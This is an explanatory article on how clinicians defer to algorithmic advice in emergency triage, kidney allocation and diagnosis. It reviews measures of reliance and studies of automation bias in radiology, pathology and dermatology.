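# Human deference to algorithmic predictions in medical triage and organ allocation, and what it means for the design of AI advice

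## What are people deferring to when a model advises on triage or organ offers?

Triage sorts patients by how urgently they need care. Organ allocation determines which patient on a waiting list receives a donated organ. Both require distributing scarce resources quickly, and in both, clinicians now use software that estimates what will happen to a patient or an organ. A nurse or surgeon still makes the final decision. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (Bhat, 2026) summarises a Toronto meeting of transplant clinicians and researchers at which several speakers stressed clinician oversight of these tools.

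That kind of oversight assumes the clinician still forms a view of the case. People defer when they adopt a model's output in place of their own judgement, whether or not that is wise. How much they give up depends on whether the output is a place in a queue, a grade for a kidney, a forecast or an instruction.

### A nurse assigns an acuity level

A triage nurse in an emergency department has a few minutes to decide how soon each arriving patient needs a doctor. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a procedure for assigning each patient one of five acuity levels, from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent).

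The nurse works through four questions, which teaching slides from TTUHSC, a Texas health sciences university, lay out as a flow chart. A patient who needs an immediate lifesaving intervention is level 1, and a high-risk patient who should not wait is level 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many resources, such as blood tests or scans, the patient will need before staff can admit, discharge or transfer them. None points to level 5, one to level 4 and several to level 3. Last, the nurse checks the vital signs and considers moving the patient up to level 2 if they fall in a danger zone. The patient's skin, pulse and breathing may be enough to determine the level before anyone takes a full set of measurements.

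The resource question already asks nurses for a forecast. An older version of the handbook, *Chapter 3. Introduction to the Emergency Severity Index*, describes nurses making the estimate from their experience of patients with similar complaints. A model therefore offers an alternative to a prediction the nurse already makes. The Emergency Nurses Association cites studies in which nurses assigned the correct triage level 59% of the time, so a good tool has plenty of room to help, and a nurse's disagreement with it is fairly weak evidence that the tool is wrong.

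Software can show the probability of an outcome, such as admission to intensive care, beside the patient's details and let the nurse choose the triage level, or it can show the level itself.

### A kidney moves down the match run

The organ decision starts at another hospital, where a donor's registration or family has authorised donation. An organ procurement organisation (OPO), which recovers organs in a region, arranges tests and enters the results in a national computer system. The system returns a match run, a ranked list of compatible patients. One list may hold thousands of names, according to *Organ allocation* (2025), a plain-language guide from LifeSource, an OPO.

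The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the national rules. Under the version of its *Policies* (2024) that took effect on 31 October 2024, the system removes candidates who are incompatible with the donor's size or blood type and ranks the rest, and the organ procurement organization (OPO) must make its offers in that order. A transplant hospital has one hour from the first notification to read the donor's data and enter a refusal or a provisional yes. Once the OPO has supplied the full data, the top-ranked patient's hospital has an hour to give a final answer. If refusals move another patient to the top, that patient's hospital has 30 minutes. The surgeon or physician responsible for the patient makes the final decision.

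Most offers end in refusal. Martinez, Nasir and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Models for Kidney Offer Acceptance*, analysed 14.2 million US kidney offers from 2015 to mid-2022 and counted about 105 that failed for every one that succeeded. Half of the accepted kidneys were accepted by the 18th position on the list, but the mean position was 665 because some kidneys went past hundreds or thousands of candidates first. Each refusal can lengthen the time a kidney spends chilled and without a blood supply, which may harm its function and gives the next surgeon a further reason to refuse. The share of recovered kidneys that were never transplanted rose from 5.1% in 1988 to 24.6% in 2021, according to *Cost-Effectiveness of Acceptable-Quality Deceased Donor Kidneys for Transplant in Older Candidates* (2026).

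With each offer the surgeon sees the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI), a percentile that rises with the expected risk of failure. OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI)* (2024) lists the eight facts about the donor used in the formula: age, height, weight, history of hypertension, history of diabetes, cause of death, creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) and whether death was declared after the heart stopped. The formula adds up a term for each and raises *e* to the power of the sum to get a relative risk. Diabetes adds 0.2577 to the sum, which multiplies the estimated risk by about 1.29. Dividing the donor's relative risk by the median donor's and ranking the result against all donors from the previous year gives the percentile.

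The guide works through a 52-year-old donor with hypertension who died of a stroke. The terms add up to about 0.54, so the relative risk is about 1.72, or 1.28 times the median donor's. The guide lists this donor's KDPI as 46%, which cannot be right because a donor with more risk than the median must rank above 50%. The guide's own table puts a ratio of 1.28 between 70% and 80%.

The *Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI) Guide for Clinicians* from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the transplant network, gives nearly eleven and a half years of function for kidneys with a KDPI of 20% or less, about nine for those from 21% to 85%, and more than five and a half for those above 85%. Part of the gap arises because high-KDPI kidneys have tended to go to sicker patients. The index predicts the outcome for a single kidney only roughly. Its c-statistic is about 0.60, which means that when two transplants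 are compared, the one that fails sooner had the worse score about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The formula also leaves out biopsy results, infections and any damage to just one of the donor's kidneys.

A newer tool from UNOS, the nonprofit United Network for Organ Sharing, forecasts what could happen if the surgeon declines a kidney, without recommending whether to accept it. UNOS observes that some teams decline because they expect a similar or better kidney soon. According to UNOS's *Available now*, the tool shows how long it took for 50% and 90% of similar patients to receive another offer with a KDPI below 30 or below 50, along with the patient's risk of dying while waiting. UNOS's *Predictive analytics* adds that the tool's survival curve covers the next three years and assumes no transplant.

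### What a person gives up by deferring

The match run is a rule, so a surgeon who thinks its ranking is wrong in a particular case still has no authority to move a patient up. The reason for obeying it does not depend on the ranking being right every time. Following it is more like a judge complying with a statute than a patient trusting a doctor.

A surgeon can rely on the KDPI for the general quality of a donor's kidneys while leaving open whether to accept the offer. To do this well, the surgeon has to know what the score includes. A surgeon who reads a KDPI of 40% and then marks the kidney down because the donor had hypertension makes the estimate worse by counting hypertension twice. OPTN warns against this mistake in its guide. Using the score in place of a biopsy or a look at the kidney's anatomy is the opposite mistake, because the formula includes neither. OPTN also advises against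 using a cut-off to separate good kidneys from bad, although its own rules attach consequences to particular values. For example, a hospital needs a patient's written consent before that patient can receive offers of kidneys with a KDPI above 85%.

Forecasts such as the time to the next offer replace an estimate that surgeons used to make from memory. A surgeon who trusts the forecast completely must still decide how much risk on dialysis to accept for a better kidney. UNOS intends the tool to supplement clinical judgement, and its format leaves that decision to the team.

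Martinez and colleagues instead tried to predict whether a hospital would accept an organ offer. Such a model could help an OPO send hard-to-place kidneys sooner to hospitals that will use them. But it is trained on surgeons' past decisions, so if they have been too cautious, an accurate model will reproduce their caution. The models are also not yet accurate. When the best one was set to catch a tenth of all acceptances, about four in five of the acceptances it predicted were wrong, and Martinez and colleagues judged it unready for clinical use.

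Following a recommended action involves the most deference. A nurse who accepts "level 2" from a screen accepts both an estimate of the patient's danger and someone's judgment of how much danger justifies level 2. If a model predicts a 6% chance of intensive care, the designer still has to choose whether 6% means level 2 or level 3. That choice depends on how many needless alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed emergency, but the nurse sees only the resulting level.

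Software can also act before any clinician looks at an offer. UNOS's *Three studies examine offer acceptance practices* describes Offer Filters, which let a hospital automatically screen out offers it is unlikely to accept. For a kidney that the filter screens out, the hospital deferred to the software when it turned the filter on.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

Whether a patient will deteriorate is a question of fact, so predictions can be checked against what later happens, and one model can be more accurate than another. Outcome data cannot settle whether the patient in most danger should go ahead of the patient who would gain the most years of life, because that is a question of value.

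Kidney allocation combines predictions with judgments about who should have priority. OPTN gives each adult candidate a score for expected survival after a transplant, calculated from age, years on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier transplant. For kidneys with a KDPI of 20% or less, adults in the best fifth on that score generally come before other adults. They come after patients whose antibodies rule out nearly every donor, past living donors, patients who joined the list as children, and the medically urgent. Past donors' priority does not depend on a forecast. How the survival score is used is also a policy choice. More years on dialysis worsen a candidate's score and so count against them for the best kidneys, but a rule based on urgency could use the same score to rank candidates in the opposite order. For livers, OPTN relies on a measure of how ill the patient is.

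Federal regulation also sets some of the value choices. It bars allocating organs by where a patient lives or is listed, except where its other requirements demand it, as OPTN (2019) explained when it redrew the areas used to distribute kidneys. A proposed new ranking for kidneys would make more of these choices explicit. OPTN (2024) describes ten attributes grouped under five goals, with initial weights that drew on an exercise where members of the transplant community ranked their priorities. Even the KDPI involves value choices. Until October 2024 its formula included the donor's race and hepatitis C status, and OPTN dropped both after its Minority Affairs Committee commissioned a new version.

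Triage mixes the two kinds of question. The Emergency Nurses Association found that nurses in crowded departments were setting levels by the number of free beds instead of the patient's condition, and it reworded the second triage question to stop this. A level is supposed to record how sick the patient is, even when a level 2 patient will have to wait. Triage scales in Australia, Canada and Britain tie each level to a maximum wait, so assigning a level there also determines how soon the department should see the patient.

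### The patient who is not in the room

In most of medicine, bad advice harms the patient being treated, but in organ allocation it can also harm someone else. A surgeon who accepts a kidney for a patient who will gain little from it takes it from someone further down the list, whom the surgeon will never meet. If a surgeon wrongly refuses a kidney, it spends longer in cold storage and may never be transplanted. Triage has a milder version of the problem, because placing a patient too high in the queue makes everyone below them wait longer.

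Departures from the match run have the same effect on a larger scale. To save a kidney from nonuse, OPOs sometimes leave the list and offer it directly to a hospital likely to accept it. Yu (2026), in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*, counts 4,595 kidneys that went out of sequence in 2024. The median position at which OPOs left the list had fallen from 393 to 28, so there was little evidence yet that many of these kidneys were hard to place. Yu told HCPLive that the skipped patients may have been waiting longer, and that their hospitals may never learn they were skipped. In 2025, The Alliance, an organ-donation network, posted a notice on its website reminding OPOs that they had no approved exemptions for expedited placement. OPTN (2026) records a proposal for a standard fast route with eligibility thresholds and time limits. Overriding the ranking can save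 an organ but be unfair to the patients skipped, which makes the decision hard to score as right or wrong.

### Names for the errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice while discounting evidence against it. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad advice, as when a nurse enters level 4 because the screen shows it, even though the patient is grey and sweating. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a surgeon is reassured by a low KDPI and does not check for anatomical damage, which the index does not measure.

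Algorithm aversion is the reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. People often develop it after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. The same clinician can rely on a familiar score and dismiss an unfamiliar forecast.

Those terms describe dispositions, while over-reliance and under-reliance describe what happens in a case: following wrong advice and rejecting right advice. Over-reliance can occur without any bias. Suppose a triage tool chose the correct level in 80 cases out of 100, nurses chose it in 59, and nothing on the screen or in the patient showed which 20 the tool had got wrong. A nurse who always followed the tool would make 20 errors, all of them over-reliance, compared with 41 errors for a nurse who always ignored it. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is better than one's own judgement and not otherwise,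 which in this example means following the tool every time.

Under-reliance is harder to notice, particularly in transplantation. If a surgeon disregards a sound forecast and turns down a kidney that would have worked well for the patient, the kidney goes to another hospital or is discarded, and the patient stays on dialysis, often without learning of the offer.

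## How can we tell whether someone has stopped using their own judgement?

A hospital's records can show that a nurse entered level 3 after the screen recommended it, but not whether the nurse would have done so anyway. In the earlier example, a tool picks the correct triage level 80% of the time and nurses pick it 59% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right about 47% of patients, and sometimes they will make the same mistake. A nurse who never looks at the tool will therefore agree with it about half the time, and more often if the same patients are easy for both.

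Someone who disagrees with a model may still have been influenced by it. A nurse who records a 50% risk when the model predicts 60% may have estimated 20% before seeing the prediction. People can also agree with two sources of advice at similar rates but reach their decisions differently. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a person, although they agreed with both about equally often.

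To measure deference, researchers need some idea of what the person would have decided alone. In the usual method, which comes from research on human advice, a participant gives an answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two ways of scoring the change. Researchers count how often people switch to the recommended answer when the task is a choice, and calculate the weight of advice when it is a numerical estimate.

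### Weight of advice

The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a nurse puts a patient's risk of needing intensive care at 20%, the model estimates 60%, and the nurse settles on 50%. The nurse has moved 30 of the 40 points, so the weight given to the model's advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means the nurse kept the first estimate, and 1 means the nurse adopted the model's. A negative weight means the nurse moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means the nurse overshot it.

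The ratio is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the model had said 22%, a nurse who drifted up by three points for an unrelated reason would score 1.5, and if it had said 20%, there would be no score. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which 69 people made forecasts. It excluded cases where the advice was less than five units from the first forecast and forced the remaining scores into the range from 0 to 1, which gave an average weight of 0.44 for a human expert's advice. A regression that predicted the final forecast from the first forecast and the advice gave 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.71. Two experiments can therefore report different weights partly because they calculated them differently.

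*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, uses a variant that always falls between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the estimate moved by the sum of that distance and the distance left between the final estimate and the advice. The nurse above still scores 0.75. But a nurse who responds to the model's 60% by dropping from 20% to 10% scores 0.17, which looks like mild deference. The ordinary formula gives −0.25, which shows that the nurse moved away from the advice.

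An average weight can also mislead. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed three sets of advice-taking data and found that individual weights clustered around three values in each set. An average of 0.5 could describe a ward where every nurse settles halfway between their own estimate and the model's, or one where half the nurses copy the model and the other half ignore it.

### How much weight the model deserves

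Whether 0.75 is too much depends on how accurate the nurse and the model are, and on whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Assume that both estimates are unbiased, so that neither runs too high or too low on average. Let σh be the standard deviation of the human's errors, σm that of the model's, and ρ the correlation between them. If the final estimate puts weight *w* on the model and 1 − *w* on the human, the variance of its error is:

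(1 − w)²σh² + w²σm² + 2w(1 − w)ρσhσm

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the weight that makes this variance smallest:

best w = (σh² − ρσhσm) / (σh² + σm² − 2ρσhσm)

This is the two-estimate case of a method that Bates and Granger published in 1969, which *Forecast combinations* (2022) reviews.

Suppose the nurse's errors have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the model's 10. If the errors are uncorrelated, the best weight on the model is 0.8, and the nurse who settled on 50% should have said 52%. The combined estimate has an error of about 8.9 points, slightly better than the model's 10. Weighting the two equally would give 11.2, which is worse than copying the model. A weight of 0.5, which Rosbach and colleagues cite as generally rational for independent advice, is best only when the two sources are about equally accurate.

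If the correlation is 0.5, the best weight rises to 1. In general, it reaches 1 when ρ equals σm/σh, which happens if the nurse's error is the model's error plus unrelated noise. Full deference is then rational, because the nurse uses the same chart as the model, less precisely, and has no information that the model lacks. At higher correlations, the formula gives a weight above 1, which means moving past the model's estimate, away from one's own. Few people would know the correlation well enough to try that.

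If a nurse can see that the patient is grey and sweating and the model has only the chart, the nurse's estimate draws on information the model doesn't have. It therefore deserves some weight, even if it is usually less accurate than the model's.

The formula also assumes that the error sizes and their correlation are known and stable. In practice someone has to estimate them, and *Forecast combinations* reports that methods ignoring the correlation have often done better than methods that try to estimate it. The formula treats overestimates and underestimates as equally harmful, which is doubtful in triage, where missing an emergency is worse than raising a needless alarm. It also gives a single weight for every patient, but a nurse who can recognise the patients that the model handles badly should trust it less for those patients and more for the rest.

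In *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, Bednarik and Schultze (2015) calculated the effect of people misjudging their own relative accuracy, assuming independent errors. If the nurse in the example overrated that accuracy threefold, measured by the ratio of the two error variances, then by their formulas the nurse would give the model a weight of 0.57 instead of 0.8. The final estimate would have an error of 10.3 points, a little worse than the model alone. People do seem to misplace their trust in this way. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insight was more valuable, and too little when it was less valuable.

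### Right and wrong advice

A triage level or a decision on a kidney is a choice, so there is often no distance to measure. Researchers instead sort cases by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI was right on 75% of trials. Its results work out as follows, as shares of all trials:

| | Participant followed the advice | Participant overrode the advice |
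|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | 54.2% | 20.8% |
| Advice was wrong | 15.3% | 9.7% |

Participants followed right advice or overrode wrong advice on 63.9% of trials, which the researchers count as appropriate reliance. Someone who followed the AI every time would have scored 75%. Participants overrode 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, so they could tell the two apart, but only slightly.

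The experiment also compared four versions of the screen. Appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% with the plainest version to 66.9% with the most detailed. Scores rose because participants followed the AI more often and it was usually right, not because they had become better at telling good advice from bad. The more detailed screens therefore brought no improvement under a stricter definition, quoted in a review of these measures, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which requires people to distinguish correct from incorrect advice and act on the distinction.

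*Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats a person's ability to tell good advice from bad as separate from their general willingness to accept advice. In its simulations, greater willingness helps when the AI is much more accurate than the person and hurts when the AI is less accurate. Encouraging nurses to defer to a good tool could therefore improve a hospital's results at first, but do harm if the tool's accuracy later fell.

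If researchers record people's first judgement before showing them the advice, they can also see which decisions changed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes cases where the first judgement already matched the advice, because those cases can't show whether someone relied on it. For the rest, it measures how often people keep a correct first judgement when the advice is wrong, and how often they give up a wrong one when the advice is right.

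Medical researchers call it a negative consultation when wrong advice reverses a correct first judgement. For example, a nurse might be about to enter the correct level, 2, but change it to 4 after seeing level 4 on the screen. In a positive consultation, correct advice reverses a wrong first judgement.

### Following too often or in the wrong cases

Scoring people by outcomes can make even the best available policy look like over-reliance, as with the nurse who always follows the 80% tool. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

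One definition of reliance is the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer over their own when the two differ. The ideal decision-maker sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each is to be right, and always chooses the better bet. A person over-relies if they choose the AI's answer more often than this ideal would, and under-relies if they choose it less often. Over-reliance and under-reliance therefore describe how often a person follows the AI overall, whereas the outcome measures apply these terms to single decisions.

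A person can also follow the AI at a sensible rate but in the wrong cases. To separate this fault from following the AI too often or too rarely, Guo and colleagues calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would score if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did. The reliance loss is the difference between this restricted score and the ideal decision-maker's unrestricted score. The discrimination loss is the difference between the restricted score and the person's actual score. They express both losses as a share of the largest possible gain over the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or never following it.

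Suppose a nurse and a tool disagree about 100 patients. The tool is right about 60 of them and the nurse about 40, and the patient's condition always shows which is right. An ideal decision-maker would get all 100 right, 40 more than someone who always followed the tool. Now suppose the nurse follows the tool 70 times and is right in 45 of those cases, then overrides it 30 times and is right in 15. That makes 60 correct decisions, the same as always following the tool. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the tool 70 times would get 90 right. The nurse therefore loses 10 of the 40 possible gains by following the tool too often, a reliance loss of 25%, and the other 30 by following it for the wrong patients, a discrimination loss of 75%. Telling this nurse to trust the tool less would address only the reliance loss, the smaller of the two.

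Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance only a little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from also knowing the participants' opinions. An experiment like that can show people overriding good advice, but it gives them almost no chance to improve on the AI.

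The method covers only a choice between two answers, so it cannot score a nurse who changes an estimate from 20% to 50%. The ideal is also hard to calculate when every case is unique. For their main results, Guo and colleagues fitted the ideal to the same data they were judging, which makes it look better than any real decision-maker could be. A more cautious calculation still supported their conclusions.

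### Before or after the advice

Most of these measures need a first judgement, and asking for one may change what people do next. A nurse who has just typed an estimate of 20% may think harder about the patient or feel committed to the number, so some designers use this step to reduce over-reliance. If the recommended level is already on the screen when the nurse opens the record, there may be no separate first judgement to collect.

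Showing the advice at once is closer to that kind of use, but researchers then have to infer its influence by comparing groups. Suppose they give two groups of nurses the same written case, showing one group a predicted risk of 60% and the other 30%. If the groups' final estimates average 45% and 27%, a 30-point difference in the advice produced an 18-point difference in the answers, so the nurses gave the advice an average weight of 0.6. The average doesn't show how much any one nurse deferred. The method also requires deliberately showing some people wrong advice, which is acceptable with invented patients but very hard to justify with real ones.

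Fogliato and colleagues compared the two designs by asking participants to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. One group saw the AI's prediction along with the case, while the other made a prediction first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that people who predicted first followed the AI at a rate closer to the ideal but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. A result from one design may therefore not hold for the other.

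### A worked case from pathology

Rosbach and colleagues collected the first judgement in a separate session. They asked 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Pathologists routinely make this estimate because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour. After a two-week break, the participants judged the same images again, this time shown a model's estimate and some explanation of it. In each session, they judged half the images with a ten-second countdown. The estimates came from a working model that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

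The model reduced the mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

To count negative consultations, Rosbach and colleagues called an estimate correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one kind of DNA sequencing needs at least that much tumour. Among 560 estimates made with the model, they found 38 negative consultations and 29 positive ones. The model reduced the average error, but at the threshold it was associated with more harmful reversals than helpful ones. Which result matters more depends on whether the clinic uses the percentage itself or only whether it reaches 25%.

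The reported automation bias rate of 7% is the 38 negative consultations divided by all 560 estimates. In many of those estimates, a negative consultation was impossible because the model was right or the participant had started out wrong, so the rate among the remaining cases must have been higher. There were 19 negative consultations with the countdown and 19 without it, but the average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. With so few cases, that difference is only suggestive.

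In a regression, the participant's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the model's estimate had a weight of 0.44. The model's weight was 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it. More experienced participants moved less towards the model's estimate. Participants appeared to have some sense of when to trust the model. Its weight was 0.74 when its estimate was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30, which is still considerable, when it was further away.

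These figures probably overstate the model's influence, because no group judged the images twice without it, and people rarely give exactly the same estimate two weeks apart. Suppose the true percentages vary between images with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the first estimate, the second estimate and the model's estimate each have an independent error with a standard deviation of 15 points. The same kind of regression would then give the model a weight of 0.39 even if the participant never saw its estimate, because the model's estimate contains information about the true percentage that the first estimate lacks. In practice, experts tend to repeat their own errors on the same image, which makes this effect smaller, but we can't tell from the study how much smaller.

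The same problem affects the other results. Someone who said 27% in the first session and 23% in the second might have crossed the threshold without any advice. An unusually poor first estimate is also likely to be followed by a better one, which will tend to be closer to the model's when the model is accurate. This could explain part of the difference between 0.74 and 0.30. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the negative consultations were errors unlikely to occur without the system, but confirming this would require a control group.

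### Weight given to algorithms and to people

In older research on human advice, people typically moved only about 30% of the way towards the advice, a weight of about 0.3. In 2019 Logg and colleagues reported an average weight of about 0.45 for advice from algorithms, and the readiness to use such advice became known as "algorithm appreciation". Rosbach and colleagues cite both figures, along with an average of 0.54 among general practitioners who used an algorithm to assess cancer risk. Comparing these averages is risky because the experiments differed in their tasks, participants and quality of advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, the same 69 people received both kinds of advice and gave an average weight of 0.41 to a personal AI adviser and 0.44 to a human expert.

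Several large reviews cover people's attitudes to AI, but these don't show how far people move towards its advice, because a surgeon can dislike a forecast and still be swayed by it. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from about 76,000 participants and found a slight average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation, that depended strongly on the context. MIT Sloan describes another analysis, of more than 160 studies, in which people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than a person and the task did not call for personal treatment. A surgeon might well think that choosing a kidney for a particular patient does call for personal treatment.

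*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, is the newest meta-analysis of the weight of advice. It covers more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies, and its main results do not separate algorithms from human advisers. Helmer and colleagues first model whether a person rejects the advice, adopts it completely or compromises, and then how far those who compromise move towards the advice. Compromise was the most common response overall, although in some studies people rejected advice more often than they compromised. Complete adoption was fairly uncommon. All participants had given their own estimate before they saw the advice, so the finding may not hold for a nurse who sees the recommended triage level first.

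## Do clinicians follow AI advice that is wrong, and why?

Clinicians usually make more mistakes when AI advice is wrong than when it is right. It is harder to tell how many of those mistakes the advice caused, because many experiments don't record what clinicians decide without it.

### Radiologists and a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions in advance. The first 10 suggestions were all right, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

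According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. The very experienced group had more than 15 years' experience on average but only five members, compared with 11 in each of the other two groups.

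Even the inexperienced radiologists departed from about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they were not simply copying. If the rates above hold for the 40 test images, the inexperienced group was right about 62% of the time and the very experienced group about 71%. Copying every suggestion would have given 70%.

No group read the mammograms without the AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. The 12 images with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the rest, which could explain some of the 60-point drop, but probably not all of it.

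Other research does include a baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study in which wrong recommendations significantly reduced health professionals' accuracy from its starting level. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera, in which faulty decision support made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely.

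### Outcomes that contradict the AI

Radiologists rarely learn straight away whether a reading was right. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would notice a faulty AI if they saw each patient's outcome. In two online experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. A supposed AI labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

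In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. For every 30 patients with the less favourable label, there were about ten fewer doses and, on average, five fewer recoveries than among 30 patients labelled highly sensitive.

Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others. The correct answer was 50 for both groups, so they overestimated the drug only where the AI had recommended it most strongly. Their own decisions may have kept them from noticing the error, because a physician who treats 27 of 30 patients sees only three go untreated, which is too few to judge how many would have recovered without the drug.

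In the second experiment, the drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the "less sensitive" ones, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 for the two groups, when the correct rating was zero. On average, they left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, and most of those recovered, so a shortage of untreated patients cannot explain this result.

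The AI's label explains the 20-point difference between the two ratings, but not why both were far above zero. People tend to credit a treatment when many patients recover anyway, and Vinas and colleagues had already found the same pattern among members of the public.

The physicians had good reason to follow the labels at first, because they knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them that the AI was untested. Vinas and colleagues add that medical training encourages doctors to work within established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These justifications became weaker as evidence accumulated, and by the end each physician had seen 60 outcomes.

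### Errors in a language model's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half had access to unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

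Three physicians who did not know which advice each participant had received scored the answers on the quality of the diagnosis, the evidence and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover six cases, and the flawed advice contained errors in three of them. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the loss there was about 28 points. The loss was probably larger among physicians who read the advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

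The trial shows that flawed advice is worse than sound advice, even for trained users who can ignore it. Because every group received advice, it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a randomised trial that did include an unaided group. It found the opposite problem, that physicians gained almost nothing from a model that outperformed them. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

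Nurses seldom take part in this research, so the pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) is particularly relevant to triage. It included 59 registered nurses and nine physicians, recruited through a paid survey panel that did not check their licences. Each participant read 21 short cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. For each case, they accepted or rejected the recommendation and rated their trust in it, then learned whether it was correct and gained or lost points. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

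Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). They trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than right ones on a seven-point scale, so they had some sense that something was wrong. The study doesn't show whether the participants who had doubts were the ones who accepted the advice.

Participants also failed to accept 112 of 680 correct recommendations (16%), although in 26 of those cases they ran out of time. Overall, they made the right choice 66% of the time, which is better than the 52% they would have scored by rejecting every recommendation or the 48% by accepting every one.

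### Dermatologists who kept their own diagnosis

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) found much less willingness to follow an AI. They showed 223 dermatologists 24 images of skin lesions. The dermatologists rated each lesion on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, saw the AI's rating on the same kind of scale, and could then revise their own. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was wrong on five of the 24 images.

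Dermatologists switched to the right answer in only 10% of the cases where they started out wrong and the AI was right (139 of 1,384). They kept the right answer in 86% of the cases where the AI was wrong and they had started out right (487 of 569). Their average accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, to 65%, while copying the AI would have given 79%.

Because Küper and colleagues recorded both answers, their counts show how accuracy changed after right and wrong advice:

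| | Correct before seeing the advice | Correct after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right (4,237 decisions) | 67% | 70% |
| AI was wrong (1,115 decisions) | 51% | 44% |

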